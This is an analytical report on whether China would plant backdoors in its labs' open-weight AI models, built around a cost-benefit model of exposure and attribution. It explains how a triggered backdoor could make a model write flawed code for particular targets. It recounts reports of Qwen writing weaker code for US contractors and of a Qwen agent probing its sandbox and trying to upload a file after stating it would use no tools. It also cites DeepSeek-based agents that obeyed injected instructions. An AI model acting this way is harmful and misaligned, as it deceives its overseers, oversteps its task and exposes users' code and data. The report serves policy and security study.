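# Would China's stake in open-source AI leadership keep it from planting backdoors in its labs' models?

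## Chinese open-weight models and the choice a backdoor would pose for Beijing

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies publish many of the most widely used ones, and their government treats this as a national achievement. President Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA. Officials in Washington have floated a ban on these models and worry that one of them could contain a backdoor. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that someone deliberately hides in a model and that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger.

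Beijing, meaning here the leadership of the Chinese party-state, must therefore decide whether a backdoor is worth the risk. China gains influence when foreigners build on its models, and many of them would stop if they caught the state sabotaging the models. But they also run those models next to source code and documents that Chinese intelligence would like to read.

### What an open-weight release contains

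A large language model is a huge collection of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model can predict and then generate text, as Scientific American explains. American labs mostly keep the weights of their best models on private servers, and customers use the models through an app. Open-weight developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, change it and build products on it.

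A fully open-source model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) notes that developers rarely go that far. The Chinese labs at the centre of the American debate all withhold their training data, though Chinese officials still use the term "open source". Nobody can check a model's weights for a backdoor by reading them line by line, as a programmer can with source code, and without the training data an outsider cannot search for examples that might have taught the model a hidden behaviour. The software developer Simon Willison concludes that open weights alone never let a user rule out a model adding backdoors to the code it writes.

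Much of the reassurance about Chinese models rests on self-hosting, running a downloaded model on one's own or a chosen provider's computers. Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Nikkei Asia that user data "simply cannot" flow back to Beijing from a model on the user's own infrastructure. Semafor reports a similar argument from the China specialist Samm Sacks, who says that what counts is who owns and operates the server. Both are right about data flowing back to the developer, because a file of weights does nothing by itself. The user's software loads it, feeds it text and gets text back, and the developer in China takes no part.

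A model's text can still have effects, because many companies now use models as agents, with a program that carries out the commands the model writes. If that program has a command line and an open network connection, the model can send a file to an outside address by writing a command to copy it there. Cornelißen (2026) says in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that a chat model without tools cannot upload anything, and that the danger starts when the model runs commands. A coding model can do harm even without a network connection, because its flawed code can go into a finished product, and an attacker who knows the flaw can exploit it months later. Self-hosting therefore closes the ordinary channel to the developer but does not show what training put into the weights.

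More than a dozen Chinese organisations release strong open models. Four matter most here, and Meinhardt and colleagues recorded their ownership as of December 2025. Alibaba, whose cloud subsidiary makes the Qwen models, is publicly traded. DeepSeek is a private company that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun out and finances. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, is a private startup with money from Alibaba and Tencent. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and was then still private but planning to list. It is the only one of the four with state entities among its funders. All four are champion labs, meaning developers whose success abroad the state promotes or claims as its own.

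A Chinese lab's ownership is a poor guide to how much the state could ask of it. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that DeepSeek rose with little or no direct state support. After it became famous, Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a high-level symposium, and reports followed that some of its executives faced travel restrictions.

### What counts as a backdoor

To build a backdoor, someone who controls training would add examples that pair a trigger with a harmful response. If the trigger were the name of a foreign defence ministry, the examples would contain subtly flawed code whenever a request included that name, and good code otherwise. Training would fix this association in the model's weights. A tester who never typed the name would see a normal, competent model. Jason Corso, an AI professor at the University of Michigan, called this "theoretically possible" in the Nikkei Asia article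 but said that current models struggle to retain such conditional triggers reliably.

Public debate conflates backdoors with other complaints about Chinese models, of which censorship is the most familiar. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model, when asked about Uyghur detention camps, claimed there was no evidence that they existed. Such censorship is deliberate, but anyone can find it by asking, and it gives an intelligence service no access. A slant towards Beijing also doesn't prove that anyone planted it. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes research on two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, whose answers leaned further towards Beijing when the researchers asked in Chinese. Their makers had no motive to build in that slant, so the Chinese text in the models' training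 data is the more likely source.

Every coding model sometimes writes code with ordinary security flaws that an attacker can exploit, partly because it learned from human code with the same flaws. These flaws may be just as useful to a spy as planted ones, but nobody put them there deliberately, and they usually have no trigger.

Data collection through a hosted service is different from a backdoor in a model's weights. Someone who types into a Chinese company's own app sends the text to that company's servers, and Chinese law can oblige the company to help intelligence agencies. This requires no hidden behaviour in the weights, and self-hosting the model prevents it. Governments, including China's, blur this distinction when it suits them. In July 2026 China warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, the coding tool of the American company Anthropic. According to CNA's *China warns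 of 'security backdoor' in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), the allegation was that the software could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic's servers without consent. That allegation concerns covert data collection by a program, not behaviour hidden in a model during training.

Finally, a third party may tamper with a model that its developer released clean. The licences allow people to modify the weights and post the result, which they do constantly. Cornelißen mentions that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts numerous compressed versions and coding offshoots of a single Alibaba model from August 2026. A criminal or a rival intelligence service could hide a backdoor in one such copy, or post poisoned text online in the hope that a lab will train on it. Beijing might well get the blame for either, despite having had no part in it.

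### No publicly documented case

Nobody has publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, as Viola Zhou reported in the magazine Rest of World in August 2026, in an article summarised by Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). Corso said the same month that he knew of no instance, and in late July Albergotti wrote that no solid evidence had ever confirmed the fear. Two findings about Alibaba from October 2026 have come closer to documenting one than anything before them.

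*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Hirundo asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to write applications for different customers. The model was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application when the request named a US defence contractor instead of a Chinese one. When the customer was a democracy group in Hong Kong, the chance that one user could see all the others' secrets rose by 28%. Even when the model was explicitly told to write secure code, the US contractor's applications were 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's.

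The weaker code meets two parts of the definition of a backdoor, because it is harmful and appears under a specific condition, but there is no evidence that anyone intended it. Hirundo also found that the gaps disappeared once it removed the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, which suggests that the weaker code may be a by-product of political training rather than a separate mechanism. A model that has learned to treat certain groups as hostile might serve them worse on every kind of task. Hirundo sells this kind of clean-up, so it benefits from alarming results, but its figures would be awkward for Alibaba no matter who produced them.

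The other finding drew far more attention. On 26 October the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, about a test of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a sealed environment. The model was given the defensive task of writing a rule that detects malicious downloads. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, read its network settings and issued a command to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. It had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The sandbox blocked the upload. Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and on a second run of the same prompt the model wrote a correct rule.

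Cornelißen collects critics' objections to this. Cohere published a single trace, which breaks off before the result of the call. Its follow-up script has the model complete a half-written network command, which may itself steer the model towards a web address. The 64 addresses it produced included Amazon and Microsoft hosts as well as Alibaba's. Nobody ran the same test on other companies' models for comparison. VentureBeat journalists looked for the Beijing storage address and found that it did not exist. Cohere also sells its own models to governments and used the same post to call for rules on where models come from.

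Most of the researchers who commented thought that a leftover from training was more likely than espionage. Labs train agents in thousands of practice environments, and if Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. Cohere says it cannot tell whether the behaviour was a leftover or deliberate. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch the company had seen its own models get creative about leaving their sandboxes. The details also suggest an innocent explanation, since a competent spy would be unlikely to design a tool that activates at random during a security exercise and sends a meaningless string to the manufacturer's own cloud.

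The fact that no backdoor is known to have been found in Chinese open-weight models offers some reassurance, but not much. Outsiders have had the weights on their own machines for years, and competitors like Cohere have a strong commercial reason to find something. But ordinary use never triggers a well-made backdoor, and War on the Rocks points out that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of one. The lack of findings is consistent with Beijing having held back, having hidden its work well, or never having thought the method worth the trouble.

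### The state's choice

Suppose Chinese intelligence could get a working backdoor into a champion lab's next release. Whether that would serve Beijing depends on four quantities.

- V is the extra intelligence value: what the backdoor would yield beyond what China's other sources already provide.
- p is the chance of exposure, meaning that somebody discovers the backdoor and makes it public.
- q is the chance of attribution once exposure has happened, meaning that foreign users and governments become convinced that the Chinese state was responsible.
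- L is the loss to Beijing if both happen.

L is the state's loss, so it includes the company's lost sales only to the extent that the state cares about them. Its main component is damage to the open-source lead, the leading position of Chinese open-weight models in worldwide use. That lead brings soft power, which is influence through attraction and goodwill. It may also bring dependence, a reliance on Chinese models that gives Beijing leverage because it is hard to end.

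If Beijing leaves the model clean, it gains nothing and risks nothing. If it plants the backdoor, it gains V and loses L with probability p × q. The backdoor therefore pays only if

V > p × q × L.

Because q is the chance of attribution *given* exposure, p × q is the probability that both occur, whether or not they are independent. Dividing by L gives a break-even point of V / L, and the backdoor is worth planting as long as p × q stays below it.

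Suppose V = 10 and L = 200, in whatever unit Beijing uses to compare secrets with influence. The break-even value of p × q is then 10 / 200, or 5%. These values and the chances in the table are invented for illustration.

| Chance of exposure (p) | Chance of attribution (q) | p × q | Expected loss | Net result for Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 4 | gain of 6 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 10 | break-even |
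| 50% | 10% | 5% | 10 | break-even |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 30 | loss of 20 |

In the first row, the backdoor is a good bet even with a loss twenty times the gain. A small enough chance of getting caught therefore outweighs a large stake in the open-source lead. The two middle rows show that deniability can substitute for secrecy. A backdoor that outsiders will find half the time is no worse for Beijing than one they will find a tenth of the time, provided that hardly anyone can attribute it to the state. In the Cohere episode, Alibaba's critics had a suspicious command with a Beijing address in it and still could not show intent, and a guilty party could benefit from the same doubt.

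V counts only what a backdoor would bring in beyond what China would have obtained anyway. If a backdoor brought in material worth 30, including material worth 20 that hackers would have stolen without it, V is 10.

The formula helps sort the evidence, but it leaves out several things that could change the answer. For example, it assumes that exposure without attribution causes no loss. In practice, some foreign users would drop a model with a proven backdoor regardless of who put it there. If that smaller loss is M, the condition becomes V > p × (q × L + (1 − q) × M). With M set at 40, the expected loss in the second row of the table rises from 10 to 12, which turns a break-even case into an expected net loss.

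It also assumes that Beijing keeps all of L if it plants no backdoor. If Washington bans Chinese models on suspicion alone, Beijing loses part of L either way, and only the rest can deter it. If half of the 200 would be lost anyway, the break-even value of p × q would double to 10%.

Treating "Beijing" as a single actor is also a simplification. An intelligence service gets the credit for secrets, while the damage from a scandal falls largely on diplomats, the officials who promote the technology and the labs. Suppose the service gives L only a quarter of its full weight, or 50. In the last row of the table, its expected loss is then 7.5 against a gain of 10, so it would go ahead even though the expected loss to the state as a whole exceeds the gain by 20. Whether it could do so without asking the leadership depends on how Chinese institutions work, which the formula doesn't cover. The lab's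 engineers would also have to cooperate or fail to notice, and any of them might talk.

The risk of exposure grows over time because nobody can recall an open-weight release. Corso told Nikkei Asia that such models are hard to remove from the internet once people can download them, so outsiders can keep examining them as detection methods improve. If the chance of exposure is only 2% a year, the cumulative chance is 9.6% over five years and 11.4% over six. With q at 50%, that raises p × q from 4.8% to 5.7%, crossing the 5% break-even point. Meanwhile, the backdoor yields less as users move to newer models.

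Beijing's incentives can also change. In a war over Taiwan, a backdoor left unused for years could become very valuable, and Beijing would have less goodwill to lose in hostile countries. Chinese policy may change these incentives sooner. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see Beijing converging on a system in which labs release basic capabilities freely, submit frontier ones to a security review and keep the most sensitive models at home. Foreigners would then run weaker Chinese models than they do now, so Beijing would probably have less influence to protect and fewer valuable targets to spy on.

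## The case that Beijing would protect its labs' credibility

The argument for restraint depends on L, the loss to Beijing if a backdoor comes to light and the world blames the Chinese state. If L is large enough, no plausible amount of stolen secrets justifies the risk. There are two arguments that it is. The credibility argument is that Chinese labs offer foreigners models they can use without trusting anyone in China, and one proven backdoor would discredit that offer for every Chinese lab. The state would then lose influence it has worked to win. The dependence argument is that foreigners' reliance on Chinese models already gives Beijing power, and spying through the models would risk that power for something less valuable.

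Several analysts and researchers, named below, have defended premises of these arguments. The last step, from those premises to the conclusion that Beijing would not plant backdoors in the models, is this report's reconstruction, so citing someone for a premise does not imply that they endorse the conclusion.

### An offer that asks for no trust

In the Taipei Times, Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist who covers Asian technology, sums up the Chinese labs' pitch as "You do not have to trust us." A customer of a closed American lab has to trust the company to handle its data properly and keep its systems secure, while a customer of a Chinese open-weight lab gets the model itself and can test it, retrain it and run it on a closed network. Many American developers say they are more comfortable with an open Chinese model for this reason. Cohere, which competes with these labs and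 thinks this comfort is misplaced, also says the appeal is that customers can host the model themselves and "you don't have to trust the provider at all".

The offer matters because Chinese labs are short of trust. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, toured most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*, he told Shao that American businesses are the most valuable market, but Chinese labs can sign few contracts with them. The next best thing, he said, is for an American company to build on the free weights. When the coding company Cursor adopted Moonshot's Kimi, that was "the biggest sign of credibility" for the lab, even if Cursor paid nothing. The labs want to look good to Western audiences, and every lab Lambert's group asked to visit except DeepSeek let it in, usually with two to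 four communications staff in the room.

Some customers have trusted Chinese labs' models. In 2026 the Swedish Defence Research Agency examined whether public bodies could rely on DeepSeek. It found no technical backdoors and judged that government could use the models after a local security analysis and some adaptation, but it did not recommend DeepSeek's own website or app. Cognition AI, a San Francisco company that sells coding tools to banks and government agencies, built its SWE-1.7 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. In 2025, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike had found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. Cognition tried to reproduce this on newer models and its own tool and, according to Thorbecke, found no statistically meaningful difference.

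These customers tested the models instead of trusting the developers. If someone proved that a Chinese model had passed such tests despite having a backdoor, buyers would learn that testing cannot replace trust, and they would go back to choosing models from developers they trust. That would hurt American open-weight developers too, but it would hurt Chinese ones more, because their nationality is a large part of why customers wanted to test their models.

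This matters to Beijing only if the labs' reputation benefits the state. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, lists several possible benefits. DeepSeek showed that China was closer to the American frontier than most people had thought, and Alibaba's Qwen models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. People who build on that technology may think better of China and send more business to its cloud companies. Cheap, capable models also threaten the high prices of the American giants while Washington is trying to hold China back with chip controls. Webster adds that the government could stop these releases whenever it wanted, so it must have found the risks acceptable so far.

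That supports the premise that Beijing has something to lose. But Webster is explaining why the releases continue, and thinks Beijing has yet to decide how to balance openness against control. The benefits Webster says open models bring for now also sound modest: "good vibes, exposure, and maybe still a path to revenue". A spy chief might not give up a source inside foreign defence contractors to protect those benefits.

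Beijing defends its technology companies in public. It has vowed to retaliate if Washington sanctions Chinese AI firms, Semafor reports. In 2025 a leaked White House memo accused Alibaba of helping Chinese military operations, which Alibaba denied. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) predicted that Beijing "would not sit idly by" if it felt its corporate champions were under attack. But threats aimed at Washington are poor evidence that Beijing would have its intelligence services give up access for a company's sake, because shielding a company from foreigners doesn't require them to give up anything.

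Chinese officials know how a backdoor scare works because they have caused one. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its chips. Foreign media then reported on a commentary titled "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?", which they attributed to the Communist Party's newspaper People's Daily. Lingua Sinica's *china chatbot 26* cautions that the commentary was a less serious rebuke than those reports suggested. Even so, Chinese labs would not want foreign customers to ask the same question about them.

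### Dependence as the larger prize

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), an essay for the legal site Lawfare, compares Chinese open-weight models with the Digital Silk Road, China's drive to build communications networks abroad. Chinese state credit let poorer countries buy equipment from Huawei and ZTE that they could not otherwise afford. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in such credit to build a national network, without requiring it to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it eventually split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

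American officials feared that China was eavesdropping through Huawei's equipment. Sharma replies that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of state espionage through a Huawei backdoor, and that China's leverage came from the equipment being too embedded to remove.

Sharma concedes that model weights tie a customer to its supplier less than a telephone network does, because the customer can copy the weights and keep them forever. The leverage comes from the chips, cloud services and training that surround them. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and has promised training to 300,000 Pakistanis and 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. DeepSeek has released a model in a data format meant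 for the next generation of Chinese chips. If engineers are trained on Chinese models, and software and hardware are built around them, switching to other models becomes expensive.

According to Sharma, countries depend above all on the next release. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, says that if China stopped publishing its strongest models, existing products would keep working but fall behind.

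Some Chinese researchers describe the strategy in similar terms. In a November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party quote researchers at a state academy on combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Stickiness is business jargon for how hard a product is to give up. The committees interpret this as a way to create lasting dependence on Chinese technology. But they chose the phrases to support a warning, and the researchers' writing is not government policy.

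Sharma does not conclude that Beijing would show restraint, but the argument can be taken one step further. If Beijing's power lies in being "the supplier everyone must return to", then anything that sends customers to another supplier destroys that power. A ministry that has found a backdoor in one release will not wait for the next one. A state that understood this advantage would therefore keep backdoors out of the models and use its customers' dependence openly when it needed to.

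This step overlooks the difference between leverage and secrets. By withholding a new model, Beijing might extract a concession from a foreign ministry, but it would not learn what the ministry's officials write to each other. In the condition V > p × q × L, dependence raises L, what Beijing could lose, but does not lower V, the value of a backdoor. A backdoor that nobody discovers also does not harm the dependence, so the dependence argument, like the credibility argument, only has force if exposure is likely enough.

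Deeper dependence can even weaken the deterrent. Sharma calls today's dependence "shallow", since a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is still "a shopper". While leaving is that easy, exposure would drive many users away before Beijing had built anything durable. Once leaving is hard, users have to put up with more. Suppose, using invented numbers like those in the earlier table, that foreign reliance on Chinese models is worth 200 to Beijing today, and 80% of it would vanish after a backdoor was exposed and attributed. L is then 160. Some years later the reliance is worth 600, but only 20% of it would vanish, so L is 120. The deterrent has shrunk by a quarter even though the reliance is worth three times as much, because it also depends on the share that users could take away.

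Nvidia's experience in China is a small piece of evidence that customers with no good alternative will keep buying from a supplier their own government has called suspect. Ten months after regulators summoned the company over alleged backdoors, Lambert told Shao that Nvidia's chips were still the only ones that worked for training and that the Chinese labs all used them. The allegation was unproven, so the parallel is imperfect. Rich countries can sometimes pay to replace a suspect supplier's products, as the United States is doing with Chinese network equipment at a cost of nearly $5 billion, but many of the countries in Sharma's essay could not afford to.

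### What each argument predicts

The two arguments agree about backdoors, at least for now, and disagree about almost everything else Beijing might do with its labs' models.

| Possible conduct | If Beijing is guarding credibility | If Beijing is guarding dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a backdoor | It refrains | It refrains while users can still leave |
| Withholding new models from all foreigners | It refrains, because users would take alarm | It may do this once users have nowhere else to go |
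| Cutting off one country in a dispute | It refrains | It may do this, since leverage is for using |
| Pressing labs to open their training data to outside auditors | It has good reason to | It has little reason to |

Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. That fits a state trying to keep foreign users dependent better than one protecting its labs' credibility, but it does not refute the credibility argument, because withholding a model is different from sabotaging it. Customers who cannot get the next version can still use the current one as before. They have reason to doubt China as a supplier, but no new reason to think the model contains something hidden. Beijing could therefore neglect its labs' reputation for reliability and still protect their reputation for honesty.

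The last row of the table fits the credibility argument less well. As long as the champion labs withhold their training data, no outsider can fully check the offer that is supposed to be valuable. A government that saw the labs' credibility as a strategic asset could press them to show the data to trusted foreigners. The labs' reluctance is weak evidence, because commercial secrecy is enough to explain it and American labs are no more forthcoming. But it suggests that Beijing has not made a special effort to make the offer believable.

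The arguments also conflict with each other. Every time Beijing uses its leverage openly, it gives foreigners a reason to look for another supplier and erodes the goodwill that made them adopt the models. If coercion has already used up that goodwill, Beijing has less to lose from planting a backdoor.

### Would one lab's disgrace reach the others?

L, Beijing's loss if a backdoor is exposed and attributed, depends heavily on whether the damage spreads to other labs. Suppose the open-source lead is worth 200 to Beijing and the four champion labs account for 50 each. If exposure destroys one lab's share and leaves the rest alone, L is 50, and Beijing could accept up to a 20% chance of exposure and attribution for a backdoor worth 10. If the other three labs also lose half their shares, L is 125 and the break-even chance falls to 8%. It falls to 5% only if all four lose everything.

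The best reason to expect the damage to spread is that every Chinese lab answers to the same government. If Beijing had ordered Moonshot to plant a backdoor, nobody could be confident that it hadn't given Z.ai the same order, and Z.ai could do little to prove its innocence without opening up its training data.

Many buyers already judge models by country. Willison (2025) relays Lambert's observation that many companies could not use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models came from China. News headlines encourage this when they name a company and the capital together, as in AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). Tal Feldman, who has built AI models for the US government, wants any product based on a Chinese model to carry a label of origin, so products built on Kimi and Qwen would be marked in the same way.

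Feldman's proposal appears in *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), an article in the Global Times, a newspaper under the Chinese Communist Party. Some Chinese scholars quoted in the article also think of the labs' reputation as shared. Wang Shouyang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two colleagues told the newspaper that Washington wants to create a "chilling effect" so that companies "dare not use" Chinese open-source models. They call risk reports published by think tanks, universities and security firms a typical tactic. Chen Jing, of a Chinese think tank on technology and strategy, calls the result "soft decoupling". The article also cites a July 2026 Axios report on a push inside the American government to highlight potential backdoors instead of banning the models.

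These scholars treat the whole subject as an American information campaign and do not argue that Beijing would hold back from planting a backdoor. But if, as they maintain, rumours about one model can frighten company boards away from all Chinese models, proof of a backdoor would frighten them far more. Their account also weakens the argument that Beijing would hold back, because if foreigners will suspect Chinese models however clean they are, Beijing gains less by keeping them clean.

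There are signs that the damage might not spread so far. CrowdStrike's finding was about DeepSeek, yet Cognition still built its tool on a Moonshot model and tested the result for the same fault, which suggests it thought the labs differed. The October 2026 findings about Qwen could provide another test, but it is too soon to tell whether customers have left Alibaba, let alone Moonshot or DeepSeek. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reported Hirundo's results on the 21st, and Cohere published its post on the 26th. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst warned specifically about Qwen models, in a line that Constantin quotes, though the company's post went on to question self-hosting in general. None of these episodes involved a proven backdoor, so they can only indicate how suspicion spreads.

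A bad reputation in Washington does not necessarily hurt a Chinese lab elsewhere. Lambert found people at Z.ai "cautiously excited" that the United States had put the company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, because the listing marked them as a big deal. Sharma reports that officials in developing countries choose Chinese models for their low price and for the control that downloading them gives. A backdoor would undermine that control, but the price would still be low. The labs would probably lose the most business among customers like Cognition, which have sensitive clients and can afford an alternative.

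How far the damage spread would also depend on whom people blamed. If the evidence implicated a rogue engineer or a careless lab, other Chinese labs could present themselves as the safe choice and might even gain customers, but they could not do so if it implicated the state. Beijing would therefore suffer the loss that matters most to it only if outsiders could trace the backdoor to the state, so a planner would try to make any backdoor look like one company's failing.

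Beijing could also limit the risk to its open-source lead by planting a backdoor in a minor lab's models, but those models run in fewer places worth spying on. The models with the best access to foreign code and documents are mostly the popular ones, which also account for most of that lead.

The labs' shared reputation strengthens the case for restraint in one respect. Each lab bears only part of the harm that its own misconduct does to Chinese AI, so no lab has enough reason to protect the reputation they share. Only the central government has an interest in all the labs, so it is the most likely party in China to have a motive to forbid backdoors across the board.

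### When a stake deters

A stake deters people only if they expect to be caught, care about the future they would lose, and bear the loss themselves.

The credibility argument depends on whether inspecting a model reliably reveals a backdoor. If it does, Beijing should expect exposure and hold back. If it doesn't, the labs' offer of inspection gives customers no real assurance, and Beijing has little to fear from planting a backdoor until somebody finds a better method. Sequoia Capital is pessimistic about inspection. Deterrence, however, depends on what Chinese officials believe, and they are better placed than any customer to learn how much inspection would miss because they can ask the labs' engineers.

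They might still worry about how many people are watching. On 29 October, three days after Cohere's post, the Israeli-American security company Check Point published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), which described replaying the moment of the attempted upload 64 times. A backdoor that visibly contacts a server would now attract that kind of attention within days, but one that slips a flaw into a customer's code gives outsiders no such moment to replay.

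Most of what Beijing would lose is future benefit, so its incentive to protect its open-source lead depends on how long it expects the lead to last. Suppose the lead brings it 20 units of benefit a year, and each year counts for 10% less than the one before. A lead that lasts indefinitely is then worth 200 units (20 + 18 + 16.2 and so on), while one that lasts only three years is worth about 54. For a backdoor worth 10 units, the break-even chance of exposure and attribution is 5% in the first case and about 18% in the second, so Beijing has much less reason to protect its lead if it thinks the lead is temporary.

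China's lead in open models may be short-lived. Lambert, who calls himself an "open-models doomer", told Shao in May 2026 that he expected the gap between Chinese and American labs to widen, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the revenue to keep training larger models. An American ban could also shorten the lead's useful life, as could Beijing's own limits on what its labs may publish. Chinese leaders may be more optimistic than Lambert, which would give them more reason to protect their labs' credibility. The dependence argument in particular holds only if Beijing is willing to give models away for years before it benefits.

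Whoever decided to plant a backdoor might not bear the loss. The people at the labs have the clearest interest in a clean model, because a discovered backdoor would lose them customers even if nobody traced it to the state. Lambert describes the state's part in the industry as "very indirect", with local governments competing to help companies find offices and staff. That makes it harder for anyone in Beijing to change a training run quietly, but it also means that the officials most invested in the labs' success are often local ones, who have little part in decisions about espionage.

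The intelligence services' most immediate reason for caution may be fear of embarrassing Xi. He has publicly committed China to open-source AI, so a scandal would embarrass him as well as the company, and whoever had approved the operation would have to explain it to him. That fear would restrain officials from acting without Xi's permission, but it would not restrain them if he had approved the operation.

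## The case that Beijing would use the access

People who think Beijing would use the access argue that the Chinese Communist Party puts security ahead of commerce and that no Chinese company can refuse what it asks. They also argue that so many foreign companies now run Chinese models that an intelligence service would be foolish to leave that access unused. They expect the party to protect its labs' reputation in ordinary times but to sacrifice it for something it wants more.

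Most of this argument comes from American writing published in 2026. Its sources include Daniel Remler and Ryan Fedasiuk, think-tank researchers who previously advised the State Department, and the Republican chairmen of two House committees, who published the results of a seven-month investigation in November.

### Security before commerce

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, starts from what the party calls its core interests: sovereignty, security and development. Remler writes that the party treats these as "nonnegotiable and unlimited in scope" and tolerates no independent centre of power, so it recognises no firm line between the state and a private company. Webster took the continuing model releases to mean that Beijing finds the risks of openness acceptable. Remler sees them as a sign that the party, which guards its power closely, trusts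 its own controls enough to let advanced AI spread, and argues that the models carry its influence abroad.

But the list of core interests doesn't establish which takes priority when they conflict, and it includes development, which the open-source lead serves. China's security law is slightly more suggestive. Its first article mentions defending the political system before reform and opening up in DigiChina's English translation, *National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2015), though the order of a list is weak evidence of how leaders would trade one aim against another.

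Beijing's willingness to risk commercial damage for the sake of security is better evidence. In June 2017 it passed a National Intelligence Law that openly obliges Chinese organisations to help its spies. Within two months, the consultancy Oxford Analytica predicted in *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017) that the law would feed fears abroad about Chinese firms. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that it did, and that the countries China spies on began to scrutinise all Chinese companies. If Beijing had been anxious about its companies' reputation, it could have kept this duty out of a public statute.

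As the title of that piece suggests, though, Beijing may have misjudged the damage rather than knowingly accepted it. If so, the episode is weak evidence of what Beijing would do now, after years of watching foreign governments cite the law against Huawei and TikTok.

### A position inside foreign companies

The House investigators asked three American companies how they used Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. It thought replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take six months. The committees put Chinese models' share of downloads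 from the leading open-model site at 41% over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, predicts that the risks from Chinese models will eclipse those of TikTok, because people show these models proprietary code, business strategies and sensitive messages. Much of that material reaches China only when people use a service hosted there, but Remler's argument also covers self-hosted models. Code that a model writes for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor, so a user of no interest to Beijing can still pass a flaw on to one that is of interest.

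Remler also points to weaknesses that the models already have. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested AI agents by giving them malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely to obey than agents built on American models. Once hijacked, they sent phishing emails, downloaded malware and leaked passwords. Chinese developers know more about such weaknesses than their customers do. Remler calls that gap "an attractive lever" for the party, especially since Chinese rules require companies to report security flaws to the government before disclosing them.

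Remler writes that widespread use of Chinese models gives Chinese intelligence more to attack "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". If so, Beijing has less reason to plant a backdoor, because a spy can exploit an ordinary weakness that shows no evidence of intent. The worse the security of Chinese models, the less extra value (V) a backdoor may add.

### Could and would

Remler argues that the party can make any company serve it and that the models give its intelligence services openings they are well placed to exploit. Remler does not claim that Beijing would order a lab to train a backdoor into a model.

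Fedasiuk is more explicit about backdoors but just as careful about intent. Organisations that build on Chinese models without checking them, Fedasiuk writes, inherit whatever flaws or "deliberately engineered backdoors" those models "might contain". Fedasiuk introduces the danger of poisoned models as a problem that "is not about China, but about AI as a technology", and opposes a ban on the grounds that it would be unenforceable and hurt American developers. Fedasiuk proposes security standards and disclosure of where a service's model came from.

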